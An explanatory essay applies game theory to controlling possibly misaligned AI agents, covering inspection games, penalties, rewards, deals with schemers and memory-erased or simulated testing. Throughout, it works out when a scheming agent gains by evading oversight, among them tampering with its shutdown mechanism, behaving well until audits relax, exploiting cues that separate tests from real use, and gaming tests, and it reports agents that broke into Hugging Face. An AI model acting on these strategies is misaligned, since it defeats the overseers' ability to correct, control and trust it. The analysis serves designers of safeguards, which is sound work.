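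The best policy is to take moderate reports at face value and to treat an extreme report as the nearest report that is still safe to believe. In a simple case, a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and the AI knows which. The person chooses a number, and the loss is its squared distance from 1 if the statement is true or from 0 if it is false. If the AI is 90 per cent likely to be aligned and reports that the statement is certainly true, the person should choose 0.9. The expected loss is then 0.09, compared with 0.10 for believing the AI completely and 0.25 for ignoring it. At 60 per cent, the person should choose 0.6 and gains very little from the advice, and at 50 per cent or below the advice is useless.

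When every piece of information would improve the decision at least slightly, the AI is worth consulting whenever the probability that it is aligned is above one half. With many possible answers the threshold can be much lower, in some cases one divided by the number of answers. This is because an adversary that favoured one false answer would become predictable, so it has to spread its lies across different answers, and the answer it reports is then still more likely to be correct than any other.

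Yes-or-no decisions require more confidence that the AI is aligned. Suppose a change to the company's software is equally likely to be good or harmful, and the AI recommends whether to install it. If a good change has a value of 1 and a harmful one has a value of −1, the company should follow the recommendation when the AI is more than 50 per cent likely to be aligned. If a harmful change has a value of −9, the threshold is 90 per cent.

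*Friend or Foe* looks at limits on an AI that makes the decisions itself. The designer knows what fraction of each group of patients would benefit from a treatment, but not which patients. Treating someone who benefits scores 1, treating someone who does not scores −1, and treating nobody scores 0. Suppose 40 per cent of a group would benefit, and the designer tells the AI to treat exactly 40 per cent but lets it choose whom. The average score per member of the group can then be as high as 0.4 with an aligned AI and as low as −0.4 with a hostile one. The quota is useful because anyone can count treated patients, even if nobody can check the individual choices. An earlier version of the paper had no quota, and in one of its examples a plausible false report leads the designer to treat the 60 per cent who do not benefit, which scores −0.6.

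The designer can also restrict what the AI knows, since the details that identify patients who need treatment also identify those whom treatment would harm. Fudenberg and Liang find that where treatment seldom helps, the best restriction lets the AI see conclusive evidence that treatment will succeed, but may withhold conclusive evidence that it will cause harm. As designers become more cautious, they stop relying on the AI first in groups where the right choice is already fairly clear, and last where the odds are close to even.

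Both papers make a strong case that an AI can be worth using even if it might be hostile. But they take as given the probability the designer assigns to the AI being aligned, or the weight placed on the worst case. A capable saboteur would try to raise that probability by behaving well beforehand. In the example with a loss of 9, raising it from 85 to 95 per cent is enough to get the AI's recommendations accepted.

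### Whether smarter agents are more trouble

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that more capable agents are especially dangerous. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects powerful systems to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as reported profit, until people lose control of society's direction. Hanson treats this as a claim about *agency rents*, the extra income agents earn because the people who hire them cannot see everything they know and do. He finds it plausible that rents grow roughly in line with the value of the work. People would then lose more to their agents as AI improved, but they would also gain more.

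Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination between agents, but Hanson points out that intelligence is not among them. Most economic models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are typically modest. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to help run the kingdom, and suspects the child would do better with abler helpers. He thinks those who believe AI is different have to show why.

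Carroll's theorem supports him to some extent, because extra methods never lower the guarantee when the agent is self-interested. Rauba and colleagues add that mechanism design already defines behaviour that AI researchers have recently given new names, such as "covert subversion".

Critics reply that the models are little help in judging the dangers that worry people. Most of the models assume that the employer knows every action the agent could take. This excludes unforeseen catastrophes from the start, so the models cannot show that they are unlikely. Economists have also rarely studied agents who reason better than the people they work for, and their results often change a great deal when the assumptions change slightly. Rents are also too narrow a measure, because they cover what an agent gains from the job but not what it later does with those gains. A guard who earns only a modest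 rent could still save his wages, buy a gun and shoot his employer.

The critics' first point can also be used against them. People often hire agents whose options they do not fully understand, and if this regularly led to disaster, economists would have good reason to study it. But we may not learn much by adding unforeseen actions to a model, because the result then depends almost entirely on which ones the modeller adds.

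Stuart Armstrong's objection in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* is more damaging. He argues that human agents do betray the people they work for when they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals that stop them. The young monarch's helpers have to reckon with courts and with one another. In the computing example, such institutions keep the agent's possible theft below 1,400 hours. Hanson is right that intelligence alone does not make the contract worse, but other things may change along with intelligence. A more capable agent may be able to take more and hide more, and copies of one model may coordinate more easily than people do. Hanson himself lists easier coordination among the things that make agents harder to manage.

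### The case for planning against a saboteur

A plan that works against a pure adversary also works against any other agent with the same abilities. If the company's limits hold a saboteur to 300 hours of damage, then a self-interested agent, or one with goals nobody has imagined, cannot do more. The company therefore does not have to guess what the agent wants, which is a big advantage when one failure could be irreversible.

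*The Alignment Trap* (2025), a preprint, goes further and argues that highly capable misaligned systems naturally seek out edge cases and exploit the limits of their surroundings, which makes every deployment a worst case. The evidence for this is mixed. The Hugging Face agents did search for edge cases, but mainly ones they thought would help them pass their tests. Capable agents push hard toward their own goals, which are often not the outcomes that would hurt the designer most.

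Planning for a saboteur can also put the protection in the wrong place. Suppose an agent could make a company lose 1,000 hours by destroying a database or 300 hours by stealing computing time, and the company can permanently guard only the database or the computers. Against a saboteur, it should guard the database and accept losing 300 hours. But a self-interested agent has no interest in destroying the database and will steal the 300 hours every time, when guarding the computers would have stopped it without any loss.

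### What the designer gives up

The biggest drawback of assuming the worst is that the company can no longer rely on incentives. If it were sure that the agent was self-interested and that theft was impossible, it could count on about 825 hours from a contract that gives the agent a well-chosen share. If it plans for a saboteur, it can't count on any hours from that contract and may decide not to use the agent.

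Offering an agent resources could also discourage it from attempting something worse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before, so that they would choose 40 dollars for certain over an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. Suppose a self-interested agent has a 10 per cent chance of seizing 10,000 hours and otherwise gets nothing. If it values hours in proportion to their number, it will give up the attempt only for 1,000 hours or more, but if it values them in proportion to the square root of their number, just over 100 is enough. The proposal's weakness is that training would have to make a model cautious after failing to give it the right goals.

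Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests compensating misaligned AIs that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over, in return for help making later AIs safe. The main difficulty is credibility. As Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains, an AI has little ability to check what people tell it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* considers the credibility problem more tractable, but puts the chance of a large and clearly recognisable range of acceptable deals at less than 80 per cent.

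Cooperation can also save effort on oversight. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust or oversee. The paper proves that if the two sides' incentives are linked in a particular way, and asking is a burden to the agent, the agent cannot gain from acting more freely in a way that hurts the person. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the overseer did not know the agent's goal and could only pick a random move that avoided immediate danger. The agent learned to ask near the lava, and the pair finished the task without a safety violation. But the person in this model can intervene only when the agent asks, so a saboteur could avoid oversight by never asking.

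A designer can use different models of the agent for different decisions. For example, the designer can set limits on irreversible actions as if the agent were a saboteur, and offer rewards within those limits in case it is self-interested. But a saboteur can pretend to be self-interested, accept 500 computing hours as a reward and use them to prepare an attack. The reward therefore has to be safe even if a saboteur receives it. Hours on an isolated machine might be enough for an agent whose project can run there, and would be much less useful to a saboteur.

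## Deterrence by random inspection and penalties

Penalties look like a safer incentive than rewards because a saboteur can use a reward against the designer but can't use a penalty that way. However, penalties deter an agent only if the designer is likely to catch violations, and checking all of an agent's work may cost more than the work is worth. Tax authorities have the same problem, so they audit a sample of returns and fine the cheats they find. Mathematical models of this arrangement are called *inspection games*. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists arms control, fare evasion and pollution among their other applications.

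### The value of committing first

Suppose an agent writes software for a company. For each task, the company, as designer, chooses whether to inspect the result, and the agent chooses whether to hide a violation in it. The designer loses 1 when it inspects, which always stops the harm, and loses 10 when it misses a violation. The agent gains 4 from a missed violation, loses 6 from a caught one, and gets nothing for complying. These numbers are illustrative.

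| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Designer inspects | designer −1, agent 0 | designer −1, agent −6 |
| Designer does not inspect | designer 0, agent 0 | designer −10, agent +4 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the designer always inspects, the agent complies, and the designer then has no reason to inspect. If the designer stops inspecting, the agent violates, and the designer has a reason to inspect again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The designer inspects 40 per cent of the time, so a violation has a 60 per cent chance of gaining the agent 4 and a 40 per cent chance of losing it 6, which average to zero. The agent violates 10 per cent of the time, so each inspection saves the designer 1 on average, the same amount the designer spends on it. The designer loses an average of 1 per task, of which 0.4 comes from inspections and 0.6 from missed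 violations.

If the designer instead announces an inspection rate and commits to it before the agent chooses, the agent does better by complying at any rate above 40 per cent. By setting the rate just above 40 per cent, the designer loses only about 0.4 while inspecting hardly more often than before. The designer does better because the agent is certain that inspections will continue even though they never find anything.

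The rule has to be random to work this well, since committing to inspect every task leads to a loss of 1 and committing never to inspect leads to a loss of 10. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, show more generally that, apart from special cases involving ties, a player who can commit to a random rule does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game without commitment.

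Announcing the inspection policy beforehand gains the designer nothing against a pure adversary. A saboteur violates every time, because the penalty takes away nothing it cares about. The designer therefore loses 10 on each task it leaves uninspected and 1 on each task it inspects, so it inspects everything, whether or not it announced this beforehand. Announcing a strategy also gains nothing in any other game with a finite number of moves in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

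A designer who is unsure which kind of agent it has may still gain from commitment. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent is a saboteur. Inspecting 40 per cent of tasks deters the self-interested agent, and the saboteur's missed violations add 0.05 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.3, for a total loss of 0.7. If the chance of a saboteur is 10 per cent, the loss reaches 1, and above that the designer should inspect everything. This calculation is short because there are only two possible agents. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006) shows that a computer can quickly find the best rule against one known opponent, but that the problem is generally intractable when the opponent may be any of many types.

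### How often the designer has to inspect

The 40 per cent comes from a formula. Let G be the agent's gain from a missed violation, L its loss from a caught one, and p the chance that the designer catches a violation. Violating then gives the agent (1 − p)G − pL on average, and complying gives it zero, so the designer deters the violation if p ≥ G/(G + L).

With the penalty fixed at 6, the required inspection rate depends on the gain as follows.

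| Agent's gain | Rate if inspection always detects a violation | Rate if it detects 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 50% |
| 24 | 80% | 100% |
| 54 | 90% | no rate is enough |
| 594 | 99% | no rate is enough |

Random inspection uses fewer resources than inspecting every task, but the saving shrinks as the agent's gain from a violation grows. The designer spends 0.4 per task instead of 1 when the gain is 4, and 0.99 when it is 594. This is a problem for control because a more capable agent can usually gain more from a successful violation, while its capability does not increase the penalty.

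Imperfect inspection is worse, because it limits how large a gain the designer can deter. If inspections miss one violation in five, an agent facing inspection on every task still gets away with 20 per cent of its violations, so any gain above 24 is worth the risk. The designer then loses 1 on each inspection and another 2 on average from the violations that inspection misses. More inspections cannot help, but raising the detection rate from 80 to 90 per cent increases the largest gain that the designer can deter from 24 to 54.

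The formula also assumes that the penalty arrives before the agent can violate again. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Suppose the agent can complete ten violations, each worth 4 to it, and do the harm before anyone reads the first inspection report. At an inspection rate of 40 per cent, the designer is more than 99 per cent likely to catch at least one of the ten. But if the only consequence is a single penalty of 6, the agent gains 40 and loses 6, so even near-certain detection does not deter it. The designer has to hold back the results of the agent's work until the inspector has finished, or make the penalty grow with the number of violations.

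Von Stengel analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover and faces someone who can see each inspection as it happens. With two tasks, one inspection, and an agent that gains 1 from a missed violation and loses 1 from a detected one, the formula requires a 50 per cent chance of inspection. If the agent could not see the inspections, the designer could toss a coin to decide which task to inspect, and no violation would be worthwhile. But if the agent sees the designer use its only inspection on the first task, it can violate safely on the second. The designer's best plan is then to inspect the first task a third of the time, and the agent still expects to gain a third of a point. A designer with few inspections should therefore avoid revealing how many are left.

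Von Stengel's main result is more encouraging. Under reasonable assumptions about the payoffs, the best inspection plan does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, a number the designer usually does not know.

### Penalties for offenders with little to lose

The required inspection rate falls as the penalty L rises, so a designer could try to inspect less by threatening a larger penalty. If the penalty in the example rises from 6 to 36, inspecting 10 per cent of tasks is enough to deter a gain of 4. At a penalty of 396, inspecting 1 per cent is enough.

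This trade-off goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and punishment* (1968) treats law enforcement as a choice of how much to spend on police and courts, which affects the chance of conviction, and of how large a punishment to impose and in what form. Police are expensive, whereas a larger fine costs the state almost nothing, so it can seem best to combine very few police with enormous fines. The aim is to minimize society's total loss rather than to eliminate crime, because fighting crime is itself costly, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*. Likewise, if the company lost only 0.3 from a missed violation, it should stop inspecting and accept the violations, because deterring them would cost 0.4.

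Raising a fine above what a person can pay does not make it a stronger deterrent. Someone who owns 100 dollars can lose at most 100 dollars. If that person could gain 900 dollars from a fraud, and would forfeit the gain if convicted, a fine can deter them only if the chance of conviction is at least 90 per cent. This is one reason the form of a punishment matters as well as its size. A prison sentence can deter people who have no money because it takes away their time.

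Using the largest penalty for every violation also gives an agent that has committed a small violation no reason to avoid a larger one. Suppose a small violation is worth 1 to the agent and a large one is worth 4. The designer inspects 40 per cent of tasks and shuts the agent down for either violation, a penalty of 6. An agent that has already committed the small violation faces no extra penalty for going on to the large one, and it keeps the additional 3 if it isn't inspected, for an average gain of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If the designer instead sets a penalty of 1.5 for the small violation and 6 for the large one, going further adds an expected penalty of 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8, which cancels the gain. The lighter penalty is still enough to deter the small violation. Designers who want to discourage the worst violations therefore have to keep the penalties for minor ones below the maximum.

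### What a model can lose

The theory of Bergemann and colleagues assumes that rewards and penalties are unlimited and cost the designer nothing, and some of its strongest results depend on this assumption. In one scheme, several agents report what they know, and the designer scores each agent on how well its report predicts the others' reports. Honest reports score higher on average because each agent's private information is correlated with what the others have seen. The designer then multiplies the scores until this advantage outweighs anything an agent could gain by lying. In their example with two agents, the advantage is 2/9 of a point, so offsetting a gain of 4 from lying would take a multiplier of 18. If the agents' information were less distinctive and the advantage were only 0.01, the multiplier would have to be 400.

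A developer can easily multiply a score by 400, but whether a model would care 400 times as much depends on what the developer can do to it.

During training, a developer can assign any score to an outcome, and the training process adjusts the model accordingly. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" in this sense, to mean a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely. The model does not have to fear anything for this to work. Retraining therefore changes the agent rather than deterring it, and it can change only the behaviour that the developer detects.

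The resulting selection effect can be large. If 1,000 candidate models commit violations, 900 might do so at random and 100 only where inspectors will not find them. An inspection that finds and removes 80 per cent of the first group helps by reducing the total number of violators to 280, but it raises the share that inspectors cannot find from 10 per cent to 36 per cent. Another round of the same inspection would raise that share to 74 per cent.

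Penalties for a deployed agent mostly take away something it would otherwise have kept, such as permissions, computing time or its continued operation. How much the agent loses depends on what it expected to get. Suppose a self-interested agent earns computing time worth 2 for each task it does honestly, and the penalty is dismissal. With three more tasks to come, it would lose 6, and inspecting 40 per cent of tasks deters a violation worth 4. With one more task to come, it would lose only 2, and the required inspection rate is 67 per cent. On its last task the agent has nothing left to lose, so only certain detection would deter it. Developers replace their models often, and a model that knows it is about to be replaced has little to lose, like an offender with no money to pay a fine.

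If a thousand copies of a model share a goal, shutting down one of them barely affects the chance of achieving it. Shutting down all thousand would be a serious penalty, but it would also take away a service that the developer and its customers rely on. In practice, then, the heaviest penalties hurt the designer too, contrary to what the theory assumes, so an agent has some reason to doubt that the designer would impose them.

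### The danger in making an agent value its future

One way to give an agent more to lose is to offer it future benefits that it would want to keep. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), a November preprint, proposes managing long-lived personal AI agents roughly as employers manage staff, with bonuses, performance reviews and more authority for agents that do well.

Su derives how much an agent must value the future before it will work carefully. Suppose careful work costs the agent 4 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, careless work costs nothing and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the agent earns 10 for each success that the designer verifies. If the designer verifies every success, careful work earns the agent 5 on average and careless work earns 6, so the bonus alone does not make careful work worthwhile. If the agent also loses future bonuses when it is careless, Su's formula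 implies that it will work carefully as long as it gives the next task at least one-sixth of the weight it gives the current one. If the designer verifies only half the successes, this minimum weight rises to five-sixths. The designer can therefore inspect less if the agent values future tasks more. However, the formula is optimistic because it assumes that a careless agent always loses its position and a careful one always keeps it, even though careful work also fails one time in ten.

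But Su also points out that any scheme that makes an agent value its continued operation gives it a reason to avoid termination, and a capable agent could learn to protect itself. The earlier formula shows why a larger penalty does not solve this. Suppose an agent values its continued operation at V, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the designer will replace it next month however well it behaves. If the agent complies, it expects V/2. If it tampers with the shutdown mechanism, it keeps all of V unless the designer catches it, in which case it gets nothing. Tampering is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below 50 per cent, whatever the value of V. Increasing V gives the agent more reason to avoid ordinary violations but does not deter tampering, because the gain from tampering grows in proportion to the penalty. If the agent were certain to be replaced, tampering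 would be worthwhile unless detection were also certain.

Su proposes several precautions. New agents start with little authority, audits do not rely on what the agent reports about itself, and the designer can reset the agent at any time without negotiating. The power to reset also weakens the scheme's deterrence, because an agent that may be reset at any moment has less of a future to lose.

Current models have so far shown little sign of responding to this kind of incentive when it is only stated in words. In one experiment, Su gave a small model 60 tasks and told it that its bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. It succeeded on 87 per cent of them, compared with 90 per cent under neutral instructions, a difference well within chance. When Su gave the more valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowed a second attempt after a failure, the success rate was 100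 per cent with either wording. The test could have missed a modest benefit, because even the small model completed every task in three of the four categories under neutral instructions. In a separate simulation, removing the promise of a continued future changed the return on computing costs by only 0.1 per cent, since bonuses already gave the simulated agents enough reason to work. Su's warning is therefore an argument about more capable agents, which the experiment neither confirms nor rules out.

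### Good behaviour and the auditor's incentive to look

In the inspection game the designer inspects directly, but in AI control the inspector is often another model, whose rewards the designer also has to set. Agarwal and colleagues study a *solver* that answers questions and an *auditor* that decides whether to send each answer for a closer check. The solver gets an extra benefit from a bad answer, for example because training has favoured answers that sound persuasive even when they are wrong. The auditor earns a reward for catching a bad answer, but each audit reduces its payoff, and a false alarm reduces it further.

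If nearly every answer is good, auditing lowers the auditor's expected payoff, so it stops auditing. The solver can then give bad answers without being caught, which makes auditing worthwhile again. As in the inspection game, both sides choose at random in the only equilibrium. The audit rate equals the solver's benefit from a bad answer divided by the difference between its reward for a good answer and its reward for a bad one that the auditor catches. The share of good answers equals the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer minus the cost of an audit, divided by the sum of that reward and the penalty for a false alarm.

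With a benefit of 4, a difference of 10, a catch reward of 10, an audit cost of 1 and no false-alarm penalty, the auditor checks 40 per cent of answers, and 90 per cent of all answers are good. This reproduces the inspection game without commitment.

The solver's penalty affects only the audit rate. Quadrupling the difference from 10 to 40 reduces auditing from 40 per cent to 10 per cent and leaves the share of good answers at 90 per cent. To improve the solver's behaviour, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards. A catch reward of 100 raises the share of good answers to 99 per cent, whereas adding a false-alarm penalty of 5 to the original rewards lowers it to 60 per cent. Designers naturally want auditors to avoid false alarms, but in this model any penalty for them increases the share of bad answers.

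In the same example, Becker's trade-off depends heavily on commitment. If the designer does its own inspecting and cannot commit, raising the agent's penalty from 6 to 36 leaves the designer's loss at 1 per task, because the designer inspects less and the agent violates as often as before. If the designer can commit, the same increase reduces its loss from 0.4 to 0.1. Larger penalties therefore benefit only a designer that will keep inspecting even when it expects to find no violations.

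Agarwal and colleagues note that training generally does not settle into the random equilibrium. They instead use a controller that keeps changing both models' rewards to try to hold the pair near good answers and few audits. The method relies on models adjusting gradually in training rather than jumping straight to their best response. In experiments with a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on programming problems, it reduced hallucinations (confident but wrong answers) by up to 52 per cent relative to the best alternative tested. On a separate coding benchmark, it reduced them by 32 per cent relative to training with a fixed reward.

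Those are substantial improvements, but the solver was not trying to outwit the controller. An agent that understood the arrangement might behave well until the controller relaxed the audits and then misbehave. Against such an agent, a fixed inspection rate is probably safer than one that depends on recent behaviour.

### Whether developers keep their promises

The designer's commitment to inspect is hardest to keep when it is working, because after months in which every inspection finds the agent complying, stopping would save the company 0.4 per task and do no immediate harm.

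Repeated tasks give the company a reason to keep inspecting. If it stops and the agent notices, both sides fall back to the equilibrium without commitment, where the company loses an extra 0.6 on every later task. Keeping its promise to inspect is worthwhile as long as the company gives each task at least 40 per cent of the weight it gives the one before. But this works only if the agent would notice that inspections had stopped. An agent often starts a task with no memory of earlier ones and, as Redwood Research observes, has little ability to check what people tell it. If the company let the agent watch each inspection, the agent would notice when they stopped, but it could also count them and, as in von Stengel's model, know when it is safe to violate. A company might do better to publish its overall inspection rate afterwards, without revealing which tasks it checked.

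Promises about a company's own conduct are a stricter test, because keeping them can be far more burdensome than an inspection. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, a change the magazine Transformer covered in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could withdraw the promise because it was the company's own, and it did so when competition had made the promise harder to keep.

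Six months later, the companies began to pause voluntarily. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

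The companies gave something up by pausing, and the pauses are good evidence that developers will sometimes stop when their safeguards fail. They are weaker evidence of the kind of commitment that matters for deterrence, because the companies decided to pause after the incidents and chose for themselves what to stop and for how long. They had not bound themselves to a rule from which anyone could have predicted the consequences. The OpenAI pauses also followed failures that had become public or soon would. It is harder to know whether a company would stop for a weakness that only its own staff had noticed, while a rival was catching up. Anthropic's original pledge was supposed to cover that situation.

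A company can make a promise to inspect credible more easily than a promise to stop training. It saves little by breaking the promise to inspect, and it can use software that staff cannot switch off unnoticed to pick the tasks at random. An outside assessor with access to the logs could then compare the number of inspections with the promised rate.

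## Tests that the agent cannot tell from real use

In the inspection game, the agent knows that its task is real and is unsure only whether anyone will check the result. A designer can also make the agent unsure whether the task is real. This would be hard to do to an employee, who remembers earlier work and can ask a colleague, but an AI model starts each task with only its training and what the designer shows it. The designer can run many copies from the same starting point, erase what each of them did, and stage situations in which a violation harms nobody.

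Staging a task has two advantages over inspecting real work. A violation that the designer misses does no damage, and the designer can choose tasks whose right answers it already knows. But the agent must believe the staged task is real, or at least be unable to rule that out.

### Erasing the agent's memory

In game theory, a player has imperfect recall if it forgets something it once knew. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives the example of an AI that must act in the real world without knowing how it acted in simulation. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) work out how much such forgetting helps a designer who can only decide whether to deploy the agent, and cannot limit its options or penalise it.

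The agent is either aligned or misaligned. It faces the same choice between a good and a bad action in every test, and once more in reality if the designer deploys it. A misaligned agent gains R from a bad action in reality and loses 1 from a good one. It gets zero if it is never deployed, and it does not care what happens in the tests themselves.

If the agent knows which tasks are tests, it behaves well in them and then does as it likes in real use. The designer therefore erases its memory after each task and makes every task look the same. Because the agent cannot tell the tests from one another or from the real task, it must take the good action with the same probability in all of them. A misaligned agent does best with a probability between 0 and 1, since it never gets deployed if it always takes the bad action, and it gets deployed but loses 1 if it always takes the good action.

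If the designer runs N tests and deploys the agent only if it passes all of them, a misaligned agent does best by taking the good action with probability N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). For R = 9, this gives the following results.

| Number of tests | Chance of the good action in each task | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 20 | 86% | 5% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% |

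More tests make the agent behave better, which makes it harder to catch in any single test. They also give it more opportunities to slip, and Chen and colleagues prove that this second effect always outweighs the first, so adding tests makes a misaligned agent more likely to be caught. They call this benefit *screening*. The other benefit, *disciplining*, is that tests also improve the agent's behaviour in real use. A misaligned agent that passes ten tests still takes the good action 82 per cent of the time in real use, because it cannot tell that the tests are over.

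The designer sometimes gains more from disciplining a misaligned agent than from rejecting it, and should then set a lower pass mark. Suppose a good action in real use gains the designer 1 and a bad one loses it 1. A misaligned agent with R = 9 is willing to behave well up to 90 per cent of the time in order to be deployed. If the designer runs many tests and sets the pass mark just below 90 per cent, the misaligned agent will aim slightly above that mark and almost always pass. The designer then gains about 0.8 from deploying it, and would gain nothing from rejecting it. But if a bad action did 100 times as much harm as a good one does good, the designer would lose by deploying this agent even if it behaved well 90 per cent of the time, and should require a perfect record.

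The lenient rule also requires the designer to commit to it. A designer who profits from deploying a misaligned agent will be tempted to deploy it whatever its record, and an agent that foresees this has no reason to behave. The strict rule, unlike random inspection, works even if the agent does not believe the designer's promises, because a designer who has run enough tests wants to deploy after a perfect record and to refuse after any bad action.

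That result depends on erasing the agent's memory. If the agent remembers everything, the designer can still keep it uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random. If every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, a misaligned agent gains nothing by waiting and misbehaves in its first task, which is real only one time in a hundred. But whenever the draw is zero, the designer must deploy an agent it has never tested. Chen and colleagues prove that the tests become useless if the designer cannot commit to doing this. A misaligned agent can count its tasks, so it knows that the one after the last possible test must be real. It behaves exactly as an aligned agent would until then and misbehaves in that task, so the designer learns nothing from the tests.

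Forgetting can also benefit an aligned agent, because a pessimistic designer who cannot screen out misaligned agents will deploy none. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) likewise constructs a game in which giving an AI perfect recall hurts both players. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that repeatedly simulating an AI with altered memories might be unethical if AI systems have interests of their own.

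The theory also requires that the designer can simulate the task convincingly and judge the result, and that the agent cares about the outcome only when it is real. A mathematical proof is far easier to judge than a long project. The agents that broke into Hugging Face cared about the test itself, because they mainly wanted a better score. Testing such an agent can itself lead to real harm.

### Simulating an agent before trusting it

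*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a tester who has to pay for each simulation and may be tempted to skip it. In the main example, Alice is deciding whether to entrust $100,000 of savings to an AI run by a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes her savings and all the profit. Alice expects it to defect, so she keeps her money in the bank and neither side gains anything.

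Bobble then lets Alice pay 7,000 dollars to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do. In the new equilibrium, she simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly, while Bobble has it defect 7 per cent of the time. Alice gains 16,250 dollars on average and Bobble 25,000. If the simulation cost only 1,000 dollars, Alice would still run it five times in six, but Bobble's AI would defect only 1 per cent of the time. Alice refusing to deal with Bobble also remains an equilibrium, so the option to simulate makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

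Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that when lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that takes little effort creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides, except in special cases involving ties. They also prove that in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, being able to simulate never hurts the side that can do it. This matters for AI control because penalties and promises stop working against a saboteur, but an undetected simulation can still reveal what the saboteur would do.

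Simulation can do harm in other games. In one example, two business partners share a profit, which one of them keeps in a password-protected account. If the other could learn the password by simulating the partner who chose it, the partnership would never start. A developer similarly has reason to guard copies of its agent, since anyone who has one can test strategies against it.

These results assume that the simulation predicts the AI's exact action. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) consider an AI that chooses at random, so that a simulation reveals only the odds. In their example, cooperation gains each side 20,000 dollars, defection moves 100,000 dollars from Alice to the AI's owner, Bob, and a simulation costs Alice 2,000 dollars. Bob can submit an AI that cooperates 83.5 per cent of the time. If Alice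 simulates it, she finds that trusting it is very slightly better than refusing, so she trusts it, but her gain is smaller than the cost of the simulation. She therefore never simulates, and the outcome is the same as if simulation were unavailable.

Alice does better if she can trust Bob's AI partially. Suppose a safer arrangement halves the profit but limits any theft to 25,000 dollars, and the AI cannot tell which arrangement it is working under. The AI must then cooperate about 88 per cent of the time to earn her full trust, which leaves her enough profit to make a cheap simulation worthwhile. This is a reason for designers to have several levels of permission, because a designer who can only approve or refuse will tolerate a worse test result.

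### When the agent can sometimes tell

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that their approach fails if the AI can tell simulation from reality, and that hiding the difference may become harder as agents grow more capable. Suppose an agent cannot tell tests from real use, 90 per cent of the situations it meets are tests, every violation in a test brings a penalty of 6, and no violation in real use is caught. The odds that a given situation is a test are 9 to 1, so by the deterrence formula the agent will risk a violation only if it would gain more than 9 × 6 = 54 from it. If the agent could recognise real use, the penalty would not deter it there.

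Suppose the agent notices a cue that is 20 times as likely in real use as in a test. The odds that it is being tested fall from 9:1 to 9:20, so the agent now puts the chance of a test at 31 per cent. It will then violate for any gain above 2.7, a threshold 95 per cent lower than before it noticed the cue, even though the designer runs as many tests and imposes the same penalty.

The designer would need 180 tests for every real task, instead of nine, to deter a gain of 54 even when the cue is present. If the cue never appears in tests, no number of tests is enough. It is usually better to remove the difference between tests and real use, either by including the cue in tests as often as it occurs in reality or by restricting real use to the kinds of situation that the tests cover.

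Chen and colleagues are more optimistic about imperfect disguise. They let the agent receive clues about whether it is in a test, and prove that with enough tests the designer can still screen out nearly every misaligned agent, provided that every clue has at least some minimum chance of appearing in a test. A misaligned agent must misbehave after some clue for deployment to be worthwhile to it, and that clue will eventually appear in a test. But the number of tests needed may be very large. If the cue in the last example appears in 1 per cent of real tasks, it appears in only one test in 2,000. A designer who runs 1,000 tests then has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing how the agent behaves when the cue is present.

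*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a large set of tests can be falsely reassuring. In its example, a company runs an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tests, deploys it if it never writes insecure code, and then uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned assistant planted a flaw at random in 1 per cent of its programs, an assistant that passed every test would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being misaligned.

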